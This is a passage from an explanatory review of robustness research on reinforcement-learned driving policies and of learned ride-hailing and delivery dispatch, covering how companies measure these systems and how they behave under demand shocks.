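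The baselines were five algorithms that maximise reward while limiting a safety cost. Each collision or departure from the road adds 2 to the cost. With one baseline, CPO, the average cost rose from about 2 without noise to over 10 at fairly low noise levels. The researchers also trained a version with an extra network that predicts how many steps remain before a violation. This version's cost stayed below 3 at every noise level.

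The extra network receives the same noisy readings as the policy, so it adds no independent information about the road. It seems to help by making the policy's actions steadier, and perhaps more cautious. Without noise, the version with predictions reached its destination in 82% of scenarios, compared with 88% for plain CPO. Each prediction also takes an average of 52 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels about 0.8 metres.

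Fan and colleagues used the traffic simulator SUMO to test a driving policy, IGCARL, against deliberate errors in its readings. The policy receives the car's own speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and velocity of six nearby vehicles, and it controls only acceleration. During training, an adversary falsifies the readings and is rewarded only for causing collisions. One training constraint limits the estimated collision risk of the policy's actions on accurate readings, and the other keeps its actions similar on accurate and false readings.

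Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, used the same manoeuvre but let the adversary alter at most five steps in a run of up to 30, so it had to learn when an error would do the most harm. To train their policy, CARRL, they stored its experiences under attack separately so that they could replay these rare moments more often.

The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target lane without a collision. DARRL is an earlier method that also trains against false observations.

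| Study | Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | PPO | 100 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| | DARRL | 98.5 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| | IGCARL | 100 | 74.5 | 87.2 |
| Wei and colleagues | PPO | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| | DARRL | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| | CARRL | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 |

In both studies, an ordinary policy that never failed on accurate readings almost always failed under attack, even when the adversary could alter only five steps. Training against attacks helped considerably. The improvement of "at least 27.9%" that Fan and colleagues report is relative, since the rise from 68.2% to 87.2% is 19 percentage points. The improvement doesn't hold at the smallest limit, 0.01, where IGCARL succeeded in 96.0% of runs, compared with 97.4% for DARRL and 99.2% for SAC, which has no special protection.

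In Fan and colleagues' results, both DARRL and IGCARL did better with an error limit of 0.05 than with a limit of 0.03. A fixed policy could not do better at the higher limit against a perfect adversary, because every error allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. Either the adversary missed some effective attacks at 0.05, or the policies differed between the two tests. In both cases, the success rates are not worst-case guarantees.

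CARRL's higher scores don't show that it is better than IGCARL, because CARRL's adversary had fewer chances to interfere. Even DARRL's score without attacks differs by 17 points between the studies. CARRL drove more slowly than PPO, averaging 11.0 metres per second without attacks to PPO's 13.0. Wei and colleagues regard this caution as justified, but a comparison with a slowed-down PPO would help show how much of the benefit comes from lower speed alone. When they raised ε to 0.07, CARRL's collision rate rose from 4.4% to 38.7%.

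### Does protection against one kind of error carry over?

Good results under random noise are weak evidence of resistance to attacks, as Zhang and colleagues found with ordinary policies.

The reverse inference is sounder in theory, because a policy that performs acceptably under every possible sequence of errors within B(s) must also do so under random errors within B(s). But Gaussian noise is not confined to B(s). If its standard deviation equals ε, about a third of readings fall outside the permitted range, and with 26 readings nearly every observation contains at least one. The training adversary may also have missed some harmful errors.

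Fan and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by adding random errors with an ε of 0.05 and measuring how far each policy's actions moved. IGCARL's actions moved by at most 0.15, while DARRL's moved by more than 0.2 in a few cases. The researchers conclude that DARRL's protection does not generalise well to random noise.

This evidence is weak. The test measured changes in action, not collisions, and Fan and colleagues say that such changes may cause discomfort rather than severe harm. The random errors were also probably much smaller than the attacks. The researchers drew them from a sphere of radius 0.05 around the true observation. If that radius is ordinary straight-line distance and the observation has 26 numbers, as in Wei and colleagues' version of the task, each number typically changes by only about 0.01, while the attacks could change every number by 0.05. A better test would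 count collisions under random errors of increasing size, for policies with and without adversarial training.

Wei and colleagues counted collisions when they tested CARRL, which was trained against occasional attacks, under constant ones. With the adversary free to interfere at every step, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of a version trained against constant attacks, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. Both rates can be lower only if more runs end with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn, so CARRL seems to avoid some collisions by waiting.

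### From lists of numbers to cameras

In all three driving studies, the policy receives a short list of numbers instead of raw sensor data. Small errors in that list are a poor model of many real faults. If glare hides a pedestrian, the perception system may leave the pedestrian out of the list, which is a much larger change than moving their position by 5%. But an adversary can also combine errors in ways that no weather or broken sensor would. A car with faulty sensors could therefore do better or worse than the success rates under these attacks.

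Several benchmarks corrupt camera or lidar data, but many don't let the resulting errors build up. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds fog, snow, rain and blur to recorded data and measures how well a system predicts the car's path. *Safety2Drive* (2025) includes tests of object detection, which is only one stage of driving, in rain, fog and sensor noise. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), a planner's collision rate on recorded drives rose from 0.09% with normal images to 1.83% with blank ones. A car that sees nothing would collide more often on a real street, but this test was open-loop, so the planner's mistakes did not affect where the car went next.

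In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test in CARLA of their system, which plans a path from camera images and lidar readings. They simulated eight camera faults, including mud on the lens, flare and motion blur, and five lidar faults, including a blocked angle of view. The faults occurred in one sensor or in both.

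In many systems that combine sensors, the network sets how much attention to give each part of the view based on what appears there, regardless of whether that part is reliable. A patch of mud can then affect the network's interpretation of the whole scene. To address this, Tao and colleagues train their system to estimate the unreliability V of each part and multiply that part's influence by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned constant. With η at 1, a part with V = 0 keeps its full influence, and one with V = 3 keeps about 5%. Software adds the faults during training, so it can also label which parts are damaged.

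With camera faults, lidar faults and both together, they report better driving scores than the baselines. The test used new routes and new fault severities but mostly the same kinds of fault as the training, so it is unclear how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind. The researchers describe their list of faults as incomplete.

### What more sensors add

A second sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail on 1% of trips. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000. But if heavy fog disables both on one trip in 200, they fail together at least 50 times as often. Combining them helps more in darkness, which impairs cameras but not lidar.

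The car must also identify which sensor is wrong. If two distance readings disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If one of three sensors is wrong, the middle reading stays within the range of the two correct ones, however large the error. This fails if two sensors share the same error.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tried to identify faulty sensors by using a policy's own predictions. They trained driving policies with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns to predict what will happen next. Their measure of surprise is

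KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)],

where h is the policy's memory, x the new sensor data and z its internal description of the scene. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is large if the new data change that description a great deal. The system looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. During training, the researchers randomly removed sensors so that the policy learned to drive without some of them.

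In closed-loop CARLA tests, researchers disrupted up to five sensors with glare, blocked views, jitter, delay or Gaussian noise. The method kept rewards higher than the baselines did as more sensors failed. Under Gaussian noise, it matched a policy trained on such noise, despite having no such training itself. But at least one sensor always worked, and the researchers chose sensors or representations that provide different data, because identical ones would suffer the same faults. One input was a simulated view from above, which a real car would have to construct from its other sensors.

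Surprising data also doesn't always mean that a sensor is faulty. If a child runs into the road and only one camera has a clear view, that camera's data may be both the most surprising and the most important. A rule that always selects the least surprising combination of sensors could discard the only correct warning. Tests therefore need to include sudden real hazards as well as broken sensors, ideally both in the same run.

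## How does learned dispatch work, and how do platforms measure it?

Unlike a driving policy, which controls one car, a dispatch system makes decisions for every free driver in a city, and each trip it assigns changes where drivers will be free later. To find out whether a learned component improves the system, a company has to measure the component's effect on the whole market.

### Matching in batches

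The simplest dispatch rule sends the nearest free driver as soon as a rider asks for a car. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* gives an example in which this wastes time. At 6:00 pm, Rider 1 asks for a car. Driver A is three minutes away and Driver B is two, so the rule sends B. At 6:01, Rider 2 asks for a car and gets A, who is ten minutes away, although B would have been only five minutes away. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 would have taken eight.

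The rule does the most harm when drivers are scarce, because the nearest driver may be far away, and long empty drives to pickups leave even fewer drivers free for the next request. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on Lyft's new algorithm, compares this to a death spiral.

Lyft therefore gathers all unmatched requests and available drivers every few seconds and matches the whole batch at once. Each possible pair of rider i and driver j gets a weight wᵢⱼ, which measures how good the match would be. The variable aᵢⱼ is 1 if the system makes the match and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is

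max over a of Σ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ,

where each driver gets at most one rider and each rider at most one driver. Mathematicians call this a maximum-weight assignment problem, and standard methods solve it exactly.

Suppose Driver 1 scores 20 with Rider X and 11 with Rider Y, while Driver 2 scores 18 with X and 4 with Y. Making the highest-scoring match first gives a total of 20 + 4 = 24. The optimiser instead matches Driver 1 with Y and Driver 2 with X, for a total of 11 + 18 = 29.

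The optimiser is constrained to assign at most one driver to each rider, whatever the weights are. If the weights are badly wrong, it can only send the wrong driver or leave someone waiting.

The weights determine what the system optimises. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi originally set them to minimise pickup distance, as Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*. Using the fare as the weight might raise drivers' income, but when requests outnumber drivers, the optimiser would keep assigning drivers to expensive trips and could repeatedly pass over a rider with a short one.

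### Setting the weights from learned values

Lyft's weights come from a value function V(s), which estimates how much an available driver will earn over the next few hours, given the place and time s. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the average is $225. The weight of a match is then

r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare, p the probability of cancellation, d the length of the trip, γ the discount factor and s′ the place and time at which the trip ends. This quantity is called the advantage. It adds the fare to the expected change in the driver's later earnings, which happens only if nobody cancels.

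Suppose V(s) is 225, p is 0.1 and discounting is negligible. A $20 trip to a place worth 215 scores 20 + 0.9 × (215 − 225) = 11. A $15 trip to a place worth 230 scores 15 + 0.9 × (230 − 225) = 19.5. The cheaper trip scores higher, as in the earlier taxi example.

Subtracting V(s) also affects which driver gets a trip when there are more drivers than requests. If a second driver is equally close to the $20 passenger but in a spot worth only 205, that driver's score for the trip is 20 + 0.9 × (215 − 205) = 29. The optimiser assigns the trip to the second driver and leaves the first where other work is likely to turn up. Qin and colleagues, who use the same kind of weight, consider this fairer to drivers.

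After a match, Lyft updates the value of the driver's starting point by temporal-difference learning, using γᵈ instead of γ to account for the trip's length. With a step size α of 0.1, the $15 trip raises V(s) from 225 to 227. Lyft treats a driver who stays idle as having made a four-second trip with no fare. This slightly lowers the value of the driver's location, so places where drivers wait a long time lose value.

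Some places have too few trips to support an estimate of their own. Lyft estimates each value as a weighted sum of contributions from map squares, time slots and vehicle types, so the estimate for a quiet street can use data from the streets around it. The company considered deep neural networks but judged them too opaque for such a critical component.

### Learning offline and learning continually

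To build DiDi's first learned dispatch system, engineers divided each city into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes, then used a period of recorded trips, such as a month, to learn a value for each hexagon in each time slot. They updated the dispatch policy every few days to weeks. DiDi used the system in more than 20 major Chinese cities. It later tested a neural network that could also use current supply and demand and transfer some of what it learned from one city to another.

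Engineers can inspect such values before release, but the values may be out of date by the time the system uses them. Lyft's system avoids this by updating its values continually while it matches drivers. Uber retrains its model weekly. Its training data includes idle periods because completed trips alone would not show which destinations leave drivers waiting for hours.

DiDi's later algorithm also learns continually. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that matches drivers every two seconds and updates its values every ten seconds. Each value depends only on location and starts at zero, so the values contain little information early in the day, and the algorithm relies more on fares then. In one city, tuning in simulation gave the fare 43% of the combined weight of fare and future value at the start of the day, and under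 1% at the end.

Updates can't wait for a trip to finish, because DiDi's infrastructure couldn't return the outcomes quickly enough. The algorithm instead uses a predicted probability of completion, c, and moves V(s) towards

c(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − c)γV(s).

A system like this adapts quickly to new requests, but it depends on a completion model trained on historical data. If riders suddenly start cancelling more often, the algorithm keeps updating its values as though most of them will travel.

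In DiDi's own simulations, continual learning raised drivers' income more than an offline neural network did in two of three cities. In the third, where riders cancelled most often, the offline network raised income by 1.53% over the old method and continual learning by 1.36%, though results varied by about 0.3 percentage points between days.

### Learned components in food delivery

Food delivery is a harder matching problem because a courier can carry several orders at once. Delivering two meals to neighbouring flats in one trip takes much less time than delivering them separately, so the total score is no longer the sum of the scores of individual matches. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

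*Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese platform Meituan handles more than 60 million orders a day. Every 30 seconds, its system assigns the new orders in each city, with up to five orders per courier at lunchtime. It splits this task into successive rounds of simple one-to-one assignments. A model trained to imitate a slower, offline optimiser chooses which orders to handle in each round.

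To score a match, Meituan needs to know which route the courier will take, which may not be the route a planner would choose. Its engineers use inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from people's behaviour and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. The model gives route ρ the probability

P(ρ) = e^(−g(ρ)) / Z,

where g(ρ) is the route's cost and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as distance, time, complexity and the courier's preferences. Training finds the weights that make couriers' actual routes most probable. If only two routes exist and their costs are 2 and 3, the model expects couriers to take the cheaper one 73% of the time.

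Meituan also allows for bad luck, such as a restaurant that runs late. The system simulates a range of preparation times and scores each match as

(1 − α) × average score + α × average of the worst scores,

where α is now the degree of caution. Suppose one courier scores 90 in nine of ten simulations and 20 in the other, for an average of 83, and another always scores 80. The first courier wins if α is 0. If α is 0.1 and the worst tenth of results counts as bad, the first scores 76.7 and the second wins. The system adjusts α every 30 minutes and tends to be more cautious at lunchtime and in extreme weather. In tests in nine cities, this adjustment raised the on-time rate by 0.27 percentage points and cut travel distance by 1.20%.

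Meituan's headline figures are much larger. Average delivery time has fallen by 20.96% and distance per order by 23.77% since the company introduced the system in 2019. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the learned parts contributed.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learned policy with a narrower job at the US delivery company DoorDash. An optimiser assigns couriers to orders and balances fast delivery against batching, in which one courier carries several orders. About every 20 seconds, the policy multiplies the optimiser's weight on speed for each store by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. Its only inputs are outstanding deliveries, courier waiting time and the local shortage of couriers.

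The reward penalises slow deliveries and extra courier time. It is averaged over a region because the choice for one store affects couriers at others nearby. To collect training data, DoorDash first chose multipliers at random in 0.5% of its regions at a time for about two days. For two more days, it chose half the multipliers at random and half with an early version of the policy. Training lowers the estimated value of choices that appear rarely in the data.

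A bad policy at DoorDash can therefore change the weight on speed by at most 20%, and the optimiser still rules out infeasible assignments. But this doesn't guarantee a limit on the harm, because a 20% change in the wrong direction might still cause long delays on an unusually busy evening.

Research systems often give learning a larger role. *Data Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for both order assignment and routing. Its evidence comes from a simulator built with Meituan's data, so it doesn't show how real couriers or restaurants would react.

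### Why splitting users into two groups fails

Websites commonly test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. In dispatch, both halves share the same drivers, so each half affects the other.

Suppose 20 riders want a car and only 12 drivers are free. A company splits the riders into two equal groups, and under the old algorithm six in each would get a ride. It then tests a new algorithm on the first group. The new algorithm assigns drivers slightly sooner, so eight riders in that group get a ride and only four in the other group do. Using the new algorithm for everyone would still produce only 12 rides, because there are only 12 drivers, but in the test it would appear to double the number of rides.

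The difference between the groups can also understate the improvement. Lyft expected its new algorithm to spread drivers more evenly across a city, which would help even riders whose matches came from the old algorithm and so shrink the difference.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

A switchback experiment avoids this by using one algorithm for everyone in a region during one block of time and the other algorithm during another block. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* describes the design Lyft used in 2021. For each region separately, Lyft randomly chose one block in each pair of consecutive blocks to use the new algorithm, and the other block used the old one. The next week, Lyft reversed the schedule so that both algorithms faced the same hours of the week. For example, if Region 1 had the new algorithm at 8 pm on the first Friday, it had the old one at 8 pm on the second.

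Drivers don't return to their old positions when the algorithm changes, so each block starts with the effects of the one before. Most of Lyft's market measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to the new algorithm. Lyft discarded data from just before and just after each switch and concluded that measuring the settled effect required blocks longer than four hours.

A simple model shows how much this carry-over can matter. Suppose the two algorithms alternate in blocks of H hours, and after each switch the market moves in a straight line to its new level over L hours, where L is no greater than H. If engineers keep all the data, then

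measured effect = true effect × (1 − L/H).

If the market takes two hours to settle, three-hour blocks show only a third of the true effect and six-hour blocks show two-thirds. Discarding the first two hours of each six-hour block recovers the full effect.

Longer blocks make each week of testing less informative, because a week contains 168 one-hour blocks but only 28 six-hour ones. Hours within a block share weather and local events, so they provide less information than the same number of hours spread across separate blocks. Lyft therefore had to run its tests for longer.

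DiDi alternated algorithms in three-hour blocks and reversed the order on alternate days. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of one algorithm's decisions may appear while the other is running. DoorDash used two-hour blocks, with some 4,000 regions split about evenly between the two settings at any time. Its couriers may respond faster to a small change in weights than Lyft's drivers do to a new matching algorithm. Wu and colleagues monitored carry-over but don't report how long the effects of a switch take to settle, which they would need to justify two-hour blocks. Couriers who cross between regions can also carry the effect of one setting into regions using the other.

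Switchbacks also miss slow changes. If a new algorithm gradually attracts more drivers to the platform, those drivers will also be working during the old algorithm's blocks, so the comparison won't count them as a benefit.

A matcher that keeps learning also makes other experiments harder to interpret. Martin tells Kellogg Insight that a pricing team normally wants everything else to stay constant during its test. If riders respond differently in the second week, the team has to work out whether the prices or the matching caused the change.

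### How large are the gains?

Lyft estimates that its new algorithm brings in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. The company measured market outcomes in the experiment and used internal models to convert them into annual revenue. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%. That reduction is relative, so a hypothetical unmatched share of 5% would fall to 4.35%.

| Source | Type of test | Reported effect |
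|---|---|---|
| *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* | Switchback in 2021 | 13% fewer requests without a driver, 3% fewer rider cancellations |
| Qin and colleagues | Three-hour blocks, neural network trained offline | 0.5–2% gains in driver income and in the shares of requests assigned and completed |
| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues | Three-hour blocks in five cities over two weeks | 1.3% more driver income |
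| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues | One launch city compared with other cities | 5.3% gain on a composite measure |
| Uber | Series of switchbacks | 0.52% more driver earnings, 2.2% fewer rider cancellations |
| Wu and colleagues | Two-hour blocks over two weeks | 0.5 percentage points more batching, 1.3 seconds less courier time per delivery |

DiDi's 1.3% increase in drivers' income is an average weighted by the number of requests, and two large cities supplied 86% of them. Income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in those two, and by 0.28% and 0.15% in two others. In the fifth, a small city, it fell by 0.74%. If each city counted equally, the average would be about 0.6%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that sending the nearest driver already works well in small cities, where requests and drivers are sparse.

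The 5.3% figure comes from a different method, synthetic difference-in-differences. After DiDi launched the algorithm throughout one large city in late December 2021, the researchers used data from 36 other cities that still had the old method. They combined these into a weighted average that had followed the launch city's trend before the launch, and calculated

effect = (change in launch city) − (change in weighted average).

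For example, if the measure rose by 8% in the launch city and by 3% in the weighted average, the estimated effect would be about 5%.

This method avoids carry-over between blocks, which the researchers give as one reason for the larger figure. If DiDi's markets settled as slowly as Lyft's, three-hour blocks could have hidden much of the benefit. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 5.3% is for an undisclosed mix of measures in one city, while the smaller figure is for drivers' income in five. The 5.3% would also include the effects of anything else that changed in that city after the launch, and the researchers say a firm conclusion would need more time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts DiDi's reliably measured gains at around one percent and notes that the existing matcher was already strong.

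At DoorDash, courier time fell by 1.26 seconds from an average of 1,163 seconds, after a statistical adjustment to reduce noise. The raw difference was 3.2 seconds. Deliveries to customers took 0.97 seconds longer on average, which Wu and colleagues describe as no significant change. The reported p-value of 0.264 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 seconds faster to 2.7 seconds slower, so any average delay was very small compared with a delivery time of over 32 minutes.

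A gain of 1% or less can still be worth a lot to a company that handles millions of trips. But all these figures come from companies that had decided to use the systems or were considering it, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

The accounts also differ in age. DoorDash's disclosure dates from June 2026, while Lyft's and DiDi's figures are for algorithms launched by the end of 2021. Lyft has kept changing its matcher since then. Uber gives no year for its results. It reports that its system runs in over 400 cities and that the company also uses the learned values to match and position autonomous vehicles.

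### What an average over ordinary weeks leaves out

A switchback estimates average performance under the conditions of the test. Suppose a new algorithm raises completed trips by 1.3% in ordinary hours but lowers them by 30% during a three-hour emergency. In a two-week test, one such emergency fills only 3 of the 336 hours. If demand is equal in every hour and the test measures the emergency's effect perfectly, the average gain is still about 1.0%, and the company would probably launch the algorithm.

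Most tests would miss the emergency. An event that happens about once a year has roughly a 4% chance of falling within a given two weeks. Even if one occurs, it may fit inside a single block, so only one algorithm runs during it in that city. The matching block a week later has ordinary demand, so comparing the two blocks mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the emergency.

DoorDash's design handles this better in principle. If a storm hits many regions, about half of them will be using the learned policy and half the standard weight, so engineers can compare the two during the storm. The published results for the whole day and for dinner don't provide that comparison. Wu and colleagues warn that the policy's reliability depends heavily on the market staying stable after deployment.

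Unusual periods also make ordinary gains harder to detect, so companies have a reason to test in quiet weeks. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that DiDi's measured gains might have been higher if supply and demand had varied less during the experiment. Lyft started its project during the pandemic, partly to make its algorithms more resilient to shocks, but its published gains are also averages over the test weeks.

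## What happens to learned dispatch when demand shifts suddenly?

A demand shock is a sudden change in the number, place or timing of requests relative to the available drivers. Some shocks, such as a crowd leaving a concert, pass within an hour, while others last for months. Lyft scores a match by adding the trip's fare to the expected change in the driver's later earnings. Different shocks make different parts of this score wrong.

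| What changes | Example | Likely effect on dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Total demand | A public holiday | Too many or too few drivers across the city |
| Location of demand | A concert in a quiet suburb | Wrong values for some places relative to others |
| Timing of demand | A match that goes to extra time | Values learned for one hour, applied to another |
| Driver supply | Drivers staying at home in a storm | Longer pickups |
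| Travel times | A closed bridge | Drivers free later than the system expects |
| Cancellations | Riders finding another way home | Wasted drives to pickups |

A change in demand that affects the whole city equally makes the scores only slightly wrong. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of cancellation, a $15 trip from a place worth 225 to one worth 230 scored 19.5. If a fall in demand halves both values, the correct score is 17.25, so a system that still uses the old values overstates the score by 2.25. The error is larger when only some places lose value.

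### When learned values are out of date

Suppose the destination of that $15 trip is an office district, and employers have just sent everyone home. A free driver there is now worth 205, but the system still believes 230. It scores the trip at 19.5, while the true score is

15 + 0.9 × (205 − 225) = −3.

Leaving the driver idle scores about 0, so an optimiser with correct values would not make this match. With the old values, it may even choose this trip over a better one. The mistake is hard to notice because the rider arrives and pays as usual, and the driver loses money only afterwards.

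A system that learns continually will correct the value gradually. With a step size of 0.1, and if every result gives a value of 205, it needs 20 updates before it scores the trip below zero. Collecting 20 results might take a few minutes in a busy district and all evening in a quiet one. In practice some results will differ from 205, because each one includes the estimated value of the driver's next destination, which may also be out of date.

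A step size of 0.5 would need only three updates but would make the estimates noisier. If individual results vary independently around a constant value with a standard deviation of $20, the estimate's typical error is about $4.60 with a step size of 0.1 and $11.50 with 0.5. The larger error could easily hide the original $5 difference between the two places.

### How a shortage gets worse

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* uses Castillo and colleagues' (2017) term "wild goose chase" for the spiral in which long pickups leave fewer and fewer drivers free.

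A simple model shows how a small increase in demand can reduce the number of completed trips. Suppose a city has N drivers, of whom I are free, and each ride takes T minutes. If the free drivers are scattered evenly, having four times as many halves the typical distance to the nearest, so the average pickup takes k/√I minutes for some constant k. The other N − I drivers are all on a pickup or a ride, so

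trips per minute = (N − I) / (T + k/√I).

With 100 drivers, 12-minute rides and k equal to 12, the results are as follows.

| Free drivers | Average pickup | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 minutes | 274 |
| 16 | 3 minutes | 336 |
| 9 | 4 minutes | 341 |
| 4 | 6 minutes | 320 |
| 1 | 12 minutes | 248 |

The fleet can complete at most about 342 trips an hour. If requests rise from 336 an hour to 360 and the platform accepts them all, the number of free drivers keeps falling. Once only one is free, the fleet completes 248 trips an hour, so 24 extra requests an hour have reduced completed trips by 88 an hour. At that point 99% of drivers are busy, so a manager who watched only utilisation would think the fleet was performing excellently.

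A platform can prevent this by holding requests until a driver is closer or by rejecting some. According to Lyft's account, both methods need precise demand forecasts, which are hardest to make during a shock.

A badly designed reward can teach a policy to use up nearby drivers even without a sudden shift in demand. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RAST-MoE-RL*, trained policies in a simulation of San Francisco to decide whether each zone should match its riders immediately or hold them for a better match. When the reward weighted waiting for a match eight times as heavily as waiting for pickup, the policy matched everyone at once. It soon ran out of nearby drivers, and the average pickup took about 29 minutes. With the opposite weighting, riders waited an average of 37 minutes for a match. The researchers added a penalty that grows whenever more than 5% of requests face long delays.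 With this penalty, riders waited about three minutes for a match and nine for pickup.

### The pandemic and a New Year's Eve in Miami

Lyft began work on its learned matcher in early 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced demand for rides. Many drivers depended on the income and kept working for the first few weeks, so there were too many drivers. Then their numbers fell too. Riders gradually returned over the next two years, but drivers did not always keep pace, and the imbalance varied by location. Stimulus payments, new variants and higher fuel prices caused further shocks. Lyft concluded that its algorithms had to adapt to local conditions and cope with a long shortage of drivers.

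Lyft built the system because of the pandemic but launched it only in late 2021, so the initial collapse in demand did not test it. The experiment before the launch ran during the recovery, so it may have included periods of shortage. Lyft doesn't report separate results for those periods.

Lyft gives one example of how the system responded to a shock. On New Year's Eve and for several days afterwards, Miami had more demand than usual and too few drivers. Lyft compared the estimated value of a driver that week with the week before. The two weeks' estimates started at similar levels, diverged on New Year's Eve and converged again in the last two days.

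This is good evidence that the estimates adapted, but not that riders got better service. The graph shows only normalised values, not pickup times, cancellations or unmatched requests. A rise across the whole city largely cancels out in the matching score, so the higher values may not have changed many matches. To measure the benefit, Lyft could have used the new matcher in some cities and the old one in others on the same New Year's Eve, then compared how many requests went unserved.

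### Simulated surges

Simulation lets researchers create a shock of known size and repeat it for each policy. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, used trip data from Shenzhen to simulate 18,000 vehicles between 4 pm and 10 pm. Their policies decide where to send empty vehicles, a task called rebalancing. They trained the policies on historical demand, with a constraint that keeps free vehicles spread across the city. In simplified form, the constraint is

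−Σ μᵢ log μᵢ ≥ p × h,

where μᵢ is the share of free vehicles in zone i and h is the value of the left-hand side when the vehicles are spread evenly. Here p sets the strictness of the constraint. For example, if one of four zones has 70% of the vehicles and the others have 10% each, the left-hand side is 68% of its maximum. A p of 0.5 allows this distribution, but a p of 0.85 does not.

The researchers then added a surge between 8 pm and 9 pm in four zones at the edge of the area, where there were normally very few requests. The smaller surge had 1,300 requests and the larger one 5,200. On a normal evening, every policy served all requests in those zones. In the smaller surge, the constrained policies served 70% to 85%, while leaving vehicles where they were or moving them with a conventional optimiser served only 30% to 40%. In the larger surge, no policy served even half. (The paper's conclusion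 mistakenly attributes the 70–85% to "extreme demand shocks".)

The larger surge may have been too big for any evenly spread fleet. Even if all 18,000 vehicles were free, the four zones would have about 153 between them. The surge produced about 1,700 requests every 20 minutes, assuming they arrived evenly over the hour. Most vehicles would have had to come from other zones, and the simulator only allowed pickups within about 850 metres.

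A policy trained only to maximise profit did worst, even worse than leaving vehicles where they were. It had learned the usual pattern of demand and sent vehicles away from the quiet zones, so few were nearby when the surge began. The constraint made the other policies more robust by keeping vehicles in zones where historical demand alone would not justify having them.

Jusup and colleagues also shuffled demand levels between time periods, so that a busy hour might come early or late. The constrained policies kept a free vehicle in about as many zones as before. But the share of zones with a free vehicle rose even when nobody moved the vehicles, so the shuffled pattern was probably no harder than the original. The measure is also weak, since a zone with one free vehicle counts as accessible however many riders are waiting there.

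Changing where vehicles start made more difference. Jusup and colleagues trained these policies with vehicles placed according to demand, then tested them with vehicles spread evenly. For a policy trained with a fixed approximation of the matching process, the share of zones where at least 90% of riders got a car fell by almost 20%. That share hardly changed for the most tightly constrained policy, which had learned from simulated matches. All policies recovered over time.

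These simulations cannot fully reproduce a wild goose chase. The limit on pickup distance prevents very long pickups, and every trip finishes within its 20-minute interval, so delays from one interval do not keep vehicles busy in the next.

### Slower roads

Tang and colleagues tested changes in travel time. To represent citywide disruption such as bad weather, they multiplied travel times by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. To represent accidents, they made trips through a few road segments take 1.5 to 3 times as long. The table shows how much each change increased the average wait for pickup.

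| Policy | Normal wait | Citywide change | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained with ACER | 596 s | +7.0% | +20.0% |
| Large conventional network | 545 s | +2.0% | +14.9% |
| Tang and colleagues' network | 523 s | +1.5% | +8.2% |

The network contains 16 smaller networks, called experts, and uses four of them for each decision, so different experts can specialise in rush hours or quiet periods. It was faster under normal conditions and lost less time in both tests.

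The citywide test is mild because the random factor is as likely to speed up traffic as to slow it down, whereas a storm would slow most trips for hours. The accident test is harder and gives better evidence of robustness, but it leaves the number and location of requests unchanged. In a real road closure, people might cancel or walk to another pickup point.

### Why an ordinary week is not a shock test

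Tang and colleagues also report that their method is robust to "unseen demand regimes", which were periods of 2019 kept out of training. The training data already included both peak and off-peak periods. Such a test can show that a policy hasn't merely memorised particular days. But demand is similar from one ordinary day to the next, so good results are little evidence of how the policy would perform on an evening when the metro closes.

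*Robust Vehicle Rebalancing with Deep Uncertainty in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,000 vehicles in Manhattan from 7 am to 9 am on 27 June 2019. A neural network forecasts a range of demand for each zone, and an optimiser plans for the worst case within those ranges. The method does not use reinforcement learning.

| Method | Average wait | Riders who gave up |
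|---|---|---|
| Average demand on previous days | 127.3 s | 5.1% |
| Neural network, single forecast | 133.3 s | 4.9% |
| Robust plan, range from past data | 123.8 s | 4.8% |
| Robust plan, range from neural network | 123.5 s | 4.9% |

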